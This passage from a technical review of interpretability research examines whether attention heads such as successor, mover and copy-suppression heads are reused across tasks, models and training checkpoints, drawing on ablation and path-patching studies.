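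Circuits transfer much better in some directions than in others. Thirteen of the 14 heads in the numerals circuit are also in the number-word circuit, which has six more. Without those six, the model keeps less than half of its performance on number words. The months circuit works poorly on both number tasks, although eight of its 13 heads are in all three circuits.

These tasks are also much more alike than IOI and Colored Objects, which Merullo and colleagues used to test mover heads. The three tasks use the same sentences, measure and required steps, and differ only in the sequence words. If the vectors for "4", "four" and "April" share an index part, as Gould and colleagues propose, a head that reads this part receives nearly the same input in all three tasks. In that case, finding L9H1 in all three circuits is good evidence that the tasks share a representation of position, but weak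 evidence that the head is useful in dissimilar tasks.

Even so, these circuits overlap less than Merullo and colleagues' pair. The numeral and month circuits share eight of the 19 heads that appear in at least one of them, or 42%, compared with 78% for IOI and Colored Objects. We can't tell from these percentages which pair of tasks has more in common, because the studies used different models, and pruning drops redundant heads that a ranking by path patching can keep.

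Sharing between tasks also weakens when the kind of sequence changes. Lan and colleagues found that alphabet sequences and decreasing sequences had some overlap with their three main tasks but more differences, so they left both out of the main comparison. The alphabet is one of the eight lists used for the successor score, which is another reason to score each list separately.

Later studies have mostly reused similar sequences. *Distilled Circuits* (2025), which examines how circuits change when researchers train one model to imitate another, adopts the numeral and number-word tasks. It uses number words to check that the successor operation doesn't depend on digits or memorised strings of numerals. This is a reasonable check, but "four" and "4" still stand for the same number. Xu's test pools days, months, ordinals and numbers, and three models of about one billion parameters continued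 76% to 81% of its sequences correctly.

### Greater-than: the same head in a different kind of task

A less similar task is predicting a later year, which Merullo and colleagues compared with Colored Objects. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied it in GPT-2 small. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit ending above 32 is a sensible answer. If $YY$ is the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ is the probability of the ending $y$, they measured

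$$\text{probability difference}=\sum_{y>YY}p_y-\sum_{y\le YY}p_y$$

which averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. They then used path patching, replacing a component's input with its input from the same sentence with a start year ending in "01". A component that normally favours endings above 32 will then favour endings above 1, which lowers the probability difference.

The circuit consists of seven heads, including L9H1, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. L9H1 contributes directly to the logits and also feeds the MLP in layer 9. The probability difference was 72.7% when only the circuit received the real start year, and fell to −36.6% when everything except the circuit received it.

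Hanna and colleagues attribute the comparison to the MLPs. They propose that the heads attend to the start year and raise its logit, and the MLPs then raise the logits of later years. This may not fully describe L9H1. Hanna and colleagues illustrate their account with the outputs of two other heads, and Lan and colleagues found that when L9H1 attends to "78", its top three outputs are "79", "80" and "81". A head that turns "32" into "33", "34" and "35" raises only valid answers. So L9H1 could be producing successors here as usual, even though the task doesn't require the next number.

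This is better evidence of reuse than the three sequence tasks provide, because the sentence is different and many answers are correct. The rest of the circuit overlaps much less. Of the seven greater-than heads, only L9H1 and L8H8 are in all three of Lan and colleagues' circuits. L8H11 is also in the number-word circuit, and L7H10 is also in the months circuit.

Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit on prompts that resemble the original to different degrees. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of increasing years it recovered 67.8%, and adding one MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%. GPT-2 small also used the circuit on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. When a prompt gave the year in which something ended and called for the year it started, the model still predicted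 later years.

On "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", where the natural continuation is "05", the model didn't give a clear answer, and Hanna and colleagues found that it relied on entirely different heads and MLPs. Finding L9H1 in the war sentences would not have told a researcher whether it works on this list, even though a list that goes up by two seems suited to a successor head.

Tigges and colleagues report that successor heads take part in the greater-than circuits of the Pythia models. They found the circuits with a gradient-based method that estimates the importance of each connection, then calculated a successor score for each head in the circuits. This shows that heads able to increment contribute to the task, but not that they do so by incrementing. A head like L12H0, which also favours later items over earlier ones, could help through that bias. The total successor score of the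 heads in these circuits falls later in training, while performance on the task holds up. Tigges and colleagues point out that fewer successor heads, each with a larger effect, could explain this.

### Intervals, dates and arithmetic in Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues repeated the pruning on Llama-2-7B, a much larger model with 1,024 heads, using bare sequences and a single backward pass. They found counterparts to two of the GPT-2 heads: L5H25 links items only when they are in order, as L4H4 does, and L20H17 attends to the latest item and increments it. L20H17's successor score is 33.3%, well below L9H1's, but the average head in this model scores 0.46%. Removing L20H17 from the circuits lowered performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. A third important head, L16H0, has no clear role.

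They then set the outputs of each circuit's 80 to 90 heads to zero and tested the model on other prompts, 50 of each type. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the model got wrong, with 100 randomly chosen heads as the control:

| Prompt | Numerals heads removed | Number-word heads removed | Months heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count up by 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
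| Count up by 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Count up by 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Add two-digit numbers | 98% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Subtract two-digit numbers | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |
| Add one-digit numbers | 62% | 46% | 92% | 16% |
| Subtract one-digit numbers | 72% | 46% | 74% | 12% |

Removing the heads used for month sequences ruins addition, which fits the idea that sequences and arithmetic share parts of the model. But the experiment removes about 8% of the model's heads at once, and pruning selected them because the model needs them to answer correctly. Some may be needed for any prompt. All the test prompts involve numbers or ordered words, so the results can't show whether the damage is specific to such prompts.

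A smaller ablation is more informative about individual heads. Lan and colleagues removed only L5H25, L16H0 and L20H17 and asked questions such as what month it will be nine months after August. Of the 43 questions the model had originally answered correctly, it now got 16 wrong (37%), compared with an average of 13% after removing three random heads. On questions about the date a given number of days later, it got 10 of 41 wrong (24%), against 9% for random heads. The wrong dates were often only a few days off, such as 12 September instead of 14 September, so the ablation seems to impair the model's counting more than its understanding of the question.

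Lan and colleagues call these results relatively weak evidence, because the model was probably already not very confident about such questions. Removing the same three heads also does not stop the model from counting. For simple sequences such as "1 2 3", they had to remove about 40 to 80 heads before the model failed on most prompts, and they suggest that the large circuits contain many backups.

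## Telling a shared operation from machinery that every task needs

Lan and colleagues' ablations in Llama-2-7B left open whether sequences and sums share an operation or whether the model needs the removed heads for every prompt. A head that every prompt needs will appear in the circuits of any two tasks, so finding it in both is not evidence that the tasks share an operation.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) raise this objection to earlier studies of reuse, including the one that found a 78% overlap between the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects. To test it, they measured how much circuits overlap for largely unrelated tasks.

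### Circuits for six unlike tasks

They studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. For each task they took 1,000 prompts and paired each one with a similar prompt that has a different answer. They then scored every head and MLP layer by

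$$\text{score}(c)=\big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)\cdot\overline{\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the component's outputs on the prompt and on its partner, $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer, and the bar is an average over several points between the two prompts. This method is called EAP-IG. The top 10% of components form the circuit for that prompt, and the task's circuit contains the components that appear in the circuits of at least half of the prompts. Li and Subramani repeated everything with a second method, RelP, which calculates the gradient differently.

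They used three main measures. Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity compares zero-ablating the circuit with zero-ablating a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP layers:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right, 30% with the addition circuit ablated, and an average of 34% with one of the other circuits ablated instead. The drops are 60 and 56 points, so the gap is 4 points, and ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on sums only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

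The real results were close to this example. The last column is the number of components that two tasks' circuits share divided by the number in either, averaged over pairs of tasks:

| Units | Method | Consistency (median) | Necessity | Specificity gap | Overlap between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 0.38 |
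| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | Near 0 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | Near 0 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers recur across prompts but are barely specific to their task, while circuits made of single neurons are task-specific but hardly recur. Mean ablation gave nearly the same gaps, 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for MLP layers.

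But much of the overlap comes from the MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of them, and each prompt's circuit has 24 components, nearly all of which are MLP layers. If two circuits each contain 24 of the 26 layers, they must share at least 22, an overlap of at least about 85% regardless of the tasks. A random set drawn from the rest of the model can't contain as many MLP layers as the circuit does, so the comparison with random components is less informative for this model.

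In Li and Subramani's study, heads are much less widely shared across tasks than MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, each of the six circuits contains roughly 30 to 45 of the model's 672 heads, and only three heads are in all six. The study still gives a reason to distrust lists of heads. Ablating only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's usually damaged other tasks as much as the first task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

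The choice of method also affects the overlap. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks did. A researcher who compares a path-patching circuit from one paper with a gradient-based circuit from another may mostly be comparing the methods.

Even within one task, the components that recur across prompts may not be the ones that produce the answer. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. On IOI, 256 features recurred in at least half of the prompts, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

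### The three heads in every circuit

All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B have 17 components in common, 14 MLP layers and the heads L4H10, L9H21 and L15H18. To see what these heads do, Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each head attends from the last position. The rest of the attention went to other parts of the prompt template:

| Head | Attention to the first token | To the body of the prompt | To the last token |
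|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% | 2% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% | 14% |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% | 2% |

L4H10 is an attention sink, a head that attends mostly to the first token. Its presence in all six circuits is odd, because the first token has nothing before it and so has the same vector in every prompt. A head that attended only to that token would write the same output on both prompts of a pair and score zero. L4H10's score must come from the rest of its attention, from changes in how much it attends to the first token, or from what it does at earlier positions. A sink can therefore enter a circuit without performing any recognisable step of the task.

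The other two heads attend to words that matter for the answer. L15H18 puts more of its attention on the body of the prompt than 99.9% of the model's heads do. It gives 34% to the digits in addition, 47% to "true" and "false" in the Boolean task and 47% to the names in IOI. In the three multiple-choice tasks, L9H21 attends to the labels of the answer options more than about 90% of heads do.

L15H18 could be a mover head, since copying a name would produce the answer in IOI. Copying can't produce the answer to a sum, but the head could move the digits to the end of the prompt for later MLP layers to add. Li and Subramani call the case study preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery. They didn't ablate the three heads one at a time or examine what each head writes. A copying score and path patching would show whether L15H18 performs one operation in all six tasks.

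### Universal heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, came across heads that every task needs while looking for heads that only one task needs. They studied six instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating every head separately takes 1,024 evaluations in Llama-3.1-8B. They instead ablated a random few per cent of the heads at a time, 100 to 200 times in that model, and estimated each head's effect with a regression:

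$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\ \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

Each of the $M$ entries of $y$ is the accuracy in one run, the matching row of $\Phi$ marks the heads missing from that run, and $x$ holds the estimated effect of each head. The last term pushes most of the effects to zero. The method assumes that the effects of a few important heads roughly add up, so it could miss heads with strong backups.

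The table gives the change in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percentage points. "Maths" averages GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and a test of plain arithmetic. "General" averages four benchmarks of reading, knowledge and common sense:

| Heads ablated | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads found on GSM8K | −50.4 | −1.0 |
| L1H29 alone | −81.3 | −37.9 |
| L1H31 alone | −81.2 | −25.8 |
| Five random heads | −2.5 | −1.1 |

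Ablating L1H29 damages maths more than ablating any other head in the table, but it isn't a maths head, because ablating it also lowered scores on programming tasks by 63.4 points. Ablating the five heads found on GSM8K harms the general benchmarks no more than ablating five random heads. Two of the five, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the damage to maths. Bair and colleagues point out that earlier work on arithmetic had found L16H21 attending to the first number in an expression and L15H13 to the second, so in this case the overlap between word problems and sums corresponds to a known operation.

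Bair and colleagues call heads like L1H29 *universal heads*. They found them in all three Llama models and in two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers and usually among the last few heads of the layer. Without L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B gave every option on multiple-choice tests an extremely low probability. When asked for various short programs, it always returned a function that checks whether a number is prime, and on another programming test it printed strings of backticks. On GSM8K it often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, whereas a model that had lost only the ability to do maths would make wrong calculations in otherwise sensible answers.

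"Universal" is slightly too strong, because ablating L1H29 changed the average score on swearing and rhyming by only 0.3 points. The swearing test counts profanities in the output, so text that would fail any other test may still pass it.

Another universal head in this model, L0H31, attends overwhelmingly to the first token. Bair and colleagues suggest that it helps establish the attention sinks that later heads rely on, but they did not test this. If they are right, ablating it would disturb many heads on any task.

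The two studies' lists of heads for Llama-3.2-3B do not overlap. Bair and colleagues' universal heads are L0H22, L0H23 and L1H23, while Li and Subramani's are in layers 4, 9 and 15. The models differ slightly because one is instruction-tuned, but the different measurements probably explain more of the mismatch. Li and Subramani's score depends on how a component's output changes between two similar prompts, so a head that makes the same contribution to every prompt scores close to zero. Zero ablation removes that contribution, which makes the head look vital.

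Mean ablation would help here because it keeps a head's constant contribution. Bair and colleagues found that mean-ablating the five maths heads cut GSM8K accuracy by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 for zero ablation. They report only zero ablation for the universal heads. If mean-ablating L1H29 did little harm, the head would be supplying something like a fixed offset rather than an operation that tasks reuse.

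### Tasks that share only an answer format

Two tasks can also share heads because their answers have the same form. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M strings of 200 symbols, each B or C, and measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed as the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They then searched for small sets of heads responsible for the change.

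With "yes" and "no" as the answer words, they selected eight heads and ablated them on a task in ordinary language. The model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other. Its accuracy was 77.2% without ablation, and ablating the eight heads lowered it by 8.2 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads selected on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points.

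Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may only help the model write that answer, rather than weigh evidence. Their search makes this more likely, because it starts from the heads that contribute most directly to the difference between the two answer words' logits. The heads also had almost no effect when the researchers ablated them at the symbols' positions instead of at the end of the prompt.

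Changing the answer words is a direct test. Li and colleagues took heads selected for the answers "various" and "successful" and measured how much of the count effect disappeared when they ablated the same heads with other answer words. They also selected new heads for each pair of words:

| Answer words | Effect removed by the original heads | Effect removed by newly selected heads | Overlap between the two sets |
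|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 77% | 81% | 0.61 |
| A / B | 70% | 86% | 0.39 |
| cat / dog | 38% | 64% | 0.24 |

A head that only compared the counts of Bs and Cs should matter about equally in every row, since the evidence doesn't change. The original heads lose about half of their effect with "cat" and "dog", so at least part of what they do depends on the answer words. They still remove more than a third of the effect, so a shared step of comparing the counts is still possible.

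Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. In the two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found one or two heads that dominate performance on three tests of hazardous knowledge, in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ablating one such head reduced accuracy on those tests and on MMLU, a broad exam, to about the 25% expected from guessing, but left accuracy on three other general benchmarks intact. Bair and colleagues think the head more likely handles the format of the questions than stores both biology and cybersecurity knowledge, as comparing those two tests alone might suggest. They found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B.

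A two-by-two design would separate the explanations. The researcher would ask the same question and an unrelated one, each once with a yes/no answer and once with different answer words. A head that processes the evidence for one question should matter in both formats, while a head that writes the answer should matter for both questions but in only one format.

### Heads that look general

Some claims of generality rest on what a head does when a researcher intervenes on its attention. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) reports "general-purpose" heads in four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks require context from an earlier sentence. For example, to translate "It is broken" into German, a model has to know that "it" refers to a lamp, which is feminine in German, to choose "sie"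 over "er" or "es".

They forced one head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word and checked whether the model then preferred the right translation more often. If $C$ is the desired share of attention, $Y$ the set of chosen tokens and $H_k$ the head's ordinary score for each other token, the new score for each chosen token is

$$\tilde H=\ln\Big(\frac{C}{|Y|\,(1-C)}\sum_{k\notin Y}e^{H_k}\Big)$$

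If there is one chosen token and the sum over the others is 4, the score becomes ln(99 × 4), or about 5.98. Softmax then gives the chosen token 396/400, or 99%, of the attention.

A general-purpose head in this study is one that improves the translations when forced to attend to several different kinds of word, such as the English cue and its German translation. The test shows that the head can pass on useful information from those words, but not that it normally attends to them. The researchers found that a head's average attention to a word did not reliably predict whether attending to it helps. Many of the kinds of word they tested also carry the same information, since "lamp" and "Lampe" both lead to "sie". One plain copying operation could explain why a head helps with both, which would be a narrower kind of generality than the label suggests. Forcing the head to attend to irrelevant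 words would show how much of the gain depends on the cue.

Widespread attention patterns can be even less informative. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared heads in 17 models with brain recordings of people completing abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. One group of the heads that best matched the recordings, called *novelty heads*, attends to the symbol that occurs only once. These heads follow shifts in people's gaze, and by the researchers' criterion an average of 47% of a model's heads have this profile.

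Removing the novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads. Llama-3.1-70B solved 71.5% of the patterns intact, 63.5% without the 800 heads with the strongest novelty profile (about a sixth of its heads), and fewer than half without 800 random heads. Pinier and colleagues then tested eight other tasks, including retrieval, verse and ordinary prose, to check whether the heads served some other purpose. Novelty heads were less important than random ones in seven of the tasks and about as important in prose. So although nearly half the heads in every model share this profile, the heads it identified were mostly unnecessary for these tasks.

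This applies only to the novelty heads. Removing the heads with the best overall match to the brain recordings did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. The extra loss peaked at 12.8 points, compared with 42.6 for heads chosen by their causal effect on the answer.

### Five checks on a claim of reuse

Wide damage doesn't prove that a head lacks a reusable operation. A head that copies words from the context should matter for names, quotations, program variables and much else, and Li and Subramani themselves suggest that overlap may reflect useful shared parts. What distinguishes such a head from L1H29 is that one can predict which tasks will suffer. These checks test that prediction:

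1. Ablate the head on tasks that don't need the claimed operation, as well as on tasks that do. For a mover head, these could be questions whose answer isn't in the prompt. Choose the tasks beforehand, and make sure the model does well on them. Gemma 2 2B got 51% on a two-way Boolean test in one of Li and Subramani's experiments, so no ablation could have lowered that score much.
2. Compare the damage with that from several random sets of heads, with the same number of heads from the same layers, since the heads that Xu selected often mattered little more than random ones.
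3. Read the wrong answers. Losing a mover head should make a model choose the wrong name from the sentence. Repeated sentences or strings of punctuation suggest that the ablation has broken something more basic, and in that case it is worth checking whether mean ablation does the same.
4. Keep the question and change the form of the answer, then keep the form and change the question. Rewording the prompts also helps to exclude heads that respond to a template.
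5. Show that the head does the same thing in each task, by measuring where it attends, what it writes and whether the model needs that particular output. If an ablation like the CSPA, which keeps only one operation, preserves most of the head's effect in every task, the claim of reuse is well supported.

The first four checks can rule out other explanations, but a head could pass them all while copying in one task and incrementing in another. The fifth takes the most work because it requires an exact description of the operation, which researchers have for only a few heads. An easier substitute is to use one task to predict how changing a head's attention will affect another task, as Merullo and colleagues did with the inhibition heads.

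## Looking for the same type in other models and during training

Even a head that passes all five checks belongs to a single trained model. Whether its operation is a general feature of language models depends on three findings that are easy to confuse:

| Finding | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The type recurs | Heads in other models pass the same tests of where they attend and what they write |
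| The task depends on the type | Ablating those heads, or patching the route from them, does more damage than doing the same to random heads from the same layers |
| One head keeps the role | The same head passes the tests at one checkpoint after another in a single training run |

A model can contain a good copying head and still complete IOI sentences without relying on it much. A task can also depend on copying throughout training while the heads that do the copying change.

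### When the types appear in Pythia

The Pythia models suit these questions because EleutherAI trained every size on the same text and released 154 checkpoints of each. Tigges and colleagues tracked the models over 300 billion tokens of training. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG at each checkpoint to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on IOI and on greater-than.

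They then scored every head in the circuit for each type, using the random-token test for induction heads, the copying score for name movers and the CSPA for copy suppression. Their successor score is stricter than Gould and colleagues' version because the next item has to rank above every other item in the dataset, not just those on its own list.

| Type | When it appears, in training tokens | Task it supports |
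|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Soon after 2 billion | IOI and greater-than |
| Successor heads | At about the same time | Greater-than |
| Name movers | Between 2 and 8 billion | IOI |
| Copy-suppression heads | In the same period, but at varying speeds and strengths | IOI |

All four types therefore form in the first 3% of training in every model that learns the tasks, whatever its size. The models learn each task as the heads form or just afterwards.

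Above a certain size, larger models didn't learn IOI sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which the heads form sets this limit. But they did not look for circuits in the two largest models, where this explanation matters most, so they have no measurements of the heads there.

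The curves from Tigges and colleagues also add up the scores of all the heads in a circuit and rescale the total for each model. This makes the timing comparable between models, but not the amount of copying or succession. The common timing may be due more to the training text than to transformers. Tigges and colleagues point to a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the text requires them. If so, models trained on the same text should learn the same skills at similar times.

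### Roles that pass from head to head

Individual heads were less stable than the head types. In the 160-million-parameter model, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11H0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks held up throughout.

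A description of L4H6 that was correct at 20 billion tokens would have been wrong for most of the rest of training. Self-repair may explain how the model compensated for the change, but Tigges and colleagues did not test this.

They did test whether the model still solved IOI in the same way. They divided the circuit into three steps: informing the S-inhibition heads, steering the name movers and writing the answer. For each step, they used path patching to measure how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected types:

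$$\text{share explained}=\frac{\sum_{h\in K}|e_h|}{\sum_{h}|e_h|}$$

Here $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$ on that step, and $K$ is the set of heads of the expected types. For example, if the name movers have a total effect of 2.0 on the answer, the copy-suppression heads 1.0 and all other heads 1.0, the share is 75%. If one name mover's effect shifts to another name mover, the share stays at 75%. If half of the combined effect of the name movers and copy-suppression heads shifted to heads of no known type, the share would fall to 38%.

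In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the real share stayed above 70% for the step that writes the answer and generally above 50% for the other two. It did not change suddenly when individual heads swapped roles. Of the differences between models that Tigges and colleagues report, the largest is that the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate token heads.

This is good evidence that the sequence of steps persists, but the measure could miss some changes. A head needs a copying score of only 10% to count as a name mover, which is below the average of just under 20% for heads in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues also required that ablating the head harm performance, which excludes irrelevant heads but not those that help in some other way. The measure also pools name movers and copy-suppression heads, so it would not detect a gradual shift from copying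 the right name to suppressing the wrong one.

The best-documented changes of role come from one of the smallest models, and roles may be more stable in larger models. Tigges and colleagues compared the components of each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints and found that the circuits of larger models generally changed less. Larger models also had larger circuits (the correlation between model size and number of components was 0.72 for IOI and 0.9 for greater-than), because more heads shared each role. When many heads copy names, losing one matters less, but it is also harder to identify a single head as the name mover.

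### Copy suppression outside GPT-2 small

It is still uncertain whether L19H1 in GPT-2 medium responds to predictions. The evidence from Pythia is better, because the heads that Tigges and colleagues found there with the CSPA respond to predictions at least slightly. In Pythia's IOI circuit, these heads act directly on the logits and, unlike the name movers, do not rely on the signal from the S-inhibition heads.

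*Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026) shows how such heads develop. Early in training, Pythia models tend to give the wrong name in IOI sentences a higher logit than the right one. For the 160-million-parameter model, the share of prompts in which the right name had the higher logit fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 (about 4 billion tokens), below the 50% expected from guessing, and later rose to nearly 100%. The model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily over the same period, from 3.73 to 2.68, so the loss alone would not have revealed the dip. Both names had low average probabilities at step 2,000, 2.4% for the wrong, repeated name and 1.2% for the right one.

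The researchers traced part of this preference to heads that copy the repeated name. Using one set of prompts, they selected the heads whose removal helped the right name, which were 21 of the 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter model. They then tested these heads on prompts with other names and wording. Replacing each head's output with its average over prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80, roughly cancelling the model's average preference for the wrong name (−0.75). The same procedure removed only about 40% of the wrong preference in the 410-million-parameter model and 70% in the one-billion-parameter model.

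The test for copying changed only the name that the heads read at its first mention. The heads' output shifted towards the new name in every model.

Next they took the suppressing head of each finished model and followed it back to the low point:

| Model and head | Attention to the second mention, low point → end | Direct effect on the repeated name, low point → end | Logit difference at the low point, before → after transplant |
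|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, L8H9 | 0.9% → 93% | −0.03 → −6.22 | −0.75 → +0.85 |
| 410M, L12H12 | 6% → 34% | −0.005 → −2.10 | −0.70 → +1.88 |
| 1B, L11H0 | 1.4% → 53% | −0.03 → −7.27 | −0.54 → +0.98 |

L8H9's attention to the second mention had already reached 85% a thousand steps after the low point, just as performance began to recover. Attention and effect do not always grow together. L12H12's attention to the second mention fell from 72% soon after the low point to 34% at the end of training, while its effect on the name's logit grew more than eightfold.

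The last column shows the most informative experiment, in which the researchers copied the head's final weights into the same head at the low point and changed nothing else. This made the early model prefer the right name on average and closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the final model. The transplanted head reads from the early model's residual stream, so whatever it responds to must already be there. This fits a head that responds to a prediction, because the early model already predicts the repeated name more strongly than the right one. The researchers did not distinguish this explanation from others, such as the head responding to a signal that the name has occurred twice.

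It is less certain that no head was suppressing at the low point. The researchers chose each head by its role in the finished model, and roles in Pythia can pass from one head to another, so a different head could have done some suppressing earlier and then stopped. Tracing L8H9 backwards would not reveal such a head. The low accuracy shows only that any such suppression was too weak to offset the copying.

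### Four tasks in three models

Tigges and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same training text and architecture. Xu varied the training text and the architecture. He compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on a different web corpus, and with OLMoE, which was trained on similar text but has a *mixture-of-experts* design. Such a model has many alternative MLPs in each layer and uses only a few for each token, 8 of 64 in OLMoE.

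The four tasks are IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence, and variable binding. In variable binding, the model reads where two people live and has to say where one of them lives. For each task, Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend, mean-ablated each group and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the group that did the most damage, with the change in percentage points:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
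|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads that attend to the start year, −69 | No group above 1 point | Previous token heads, −6 |
| Sequences | Heads that attend to the current item, −38 | Heads that attend to the current item, −81 | Previous token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Heads that attend to the two cities, without attention sinks, −16 | Previous token heads, −32 | Previous token heads, −38 |

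Xu concludes that no two of the twelve cells share a main cause at a similar strength, and that researchers should work out the circuit from scratch for each model instead of transferring it from another.

OLMo and OLMoE fit that conclusion poorly on variable binding. Both depend most on previous token heads, with drops of 32 and 38 points. OLMo starts from 79% accuracy and OLMoE from 91%, so each loses about 41% of its correct answers. Xu does not specify how close two effects must be to count as similar in strength.

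The names in the table also depend on small margins. In OLMoE, removing the previous token heads lowered accuracy on greater-than by 6.0 points, and removing the heads that attend to the start year lowered it by 4.6. The order reverses for logit difference, which fell by 2.21 and 2.33 respectively. OLMoE's previous token group also has eight heads, while the task-specific groups have five. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous token heads for many tasks, but bases this on three results from one model, including the greater-than result.

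### What random heads do in the same layers

For the task-specific groups, Xu repeated each ablation with ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy for the selected heads, followed by the mean and standard deviation for the random sets:

| Selected heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (IOI) | +7; random +3 ± 4 | −17; random −10 ± 9 | −18; random −1 ± 5 |
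| S-inhibition heads (IOI) | −33; random −4 ± 7 | −32; random −7 ± 9 | +1; random −11 ± 14 |
| Heads that attend to the start year (greater-than) | −69; random 0 | −1; random 0 | −5; random 0 |
| Heads that attend to the current item (sequences) | −38; random −21 ± 30 | −81; random −58 ± 18 | −2; random −21 ± 32 |

This control changes how to read the first table. The 81-point drop on sequences in OLMo is the second-largest effect in the study, but removing five random heads from the same layer causes a 58-point drop. All the selected heads are in layer 0, where removing almost any five heads disrupts the model's processing of its input. In Pythia, the drop on sequences is well within the range for random sets of heads.

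The S-inhibition row suggests that this type of head recurs across models. Removing these heads does nearly the same damage in Pythia and OLMo (33 and 32 points), and far more than removing random heads. Pythia's main cause is its previous token heads, which matter even more. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy about the same but cut the logit difference, the model's margin for the right name, from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore affect IOI in all three models but rank first in only one, so comparing only the main causes makes a difference in rank look like a difference in mechanism.

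Ablating the name movers in Pythia 1B slightly improved accuracy. Xu infers from this that these heads show the right attention pattern without causing the answer. Tigges and colleagues studied a range of models that includes Pythia 1B, and found by path patching that name movers and copy-suppression heads supply most of the direct effect on the answer.

The selection method could account for this disagreement. Xu's test selects heads that attend more to the right name than to the repeated one, so it can also select a negative head that attends to the right name and lowers its logit. Backup heads may also have compensated for the ablated ones. When Xu ablated the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, far lower than after ablating either group alone.

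The ten-draw control does not cover the previous token heads, which are the main cause in five of the twelve cells. Xu reports that removing random heads did no comparable damage there, but gives less detail. The effect of removing previous token heads also varied by task and model. It lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points on IOI but did not lower it on greater-than, and it raised OLMoE's IOI accuracy by 26 points.

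### Two reasons for caution about the comparison

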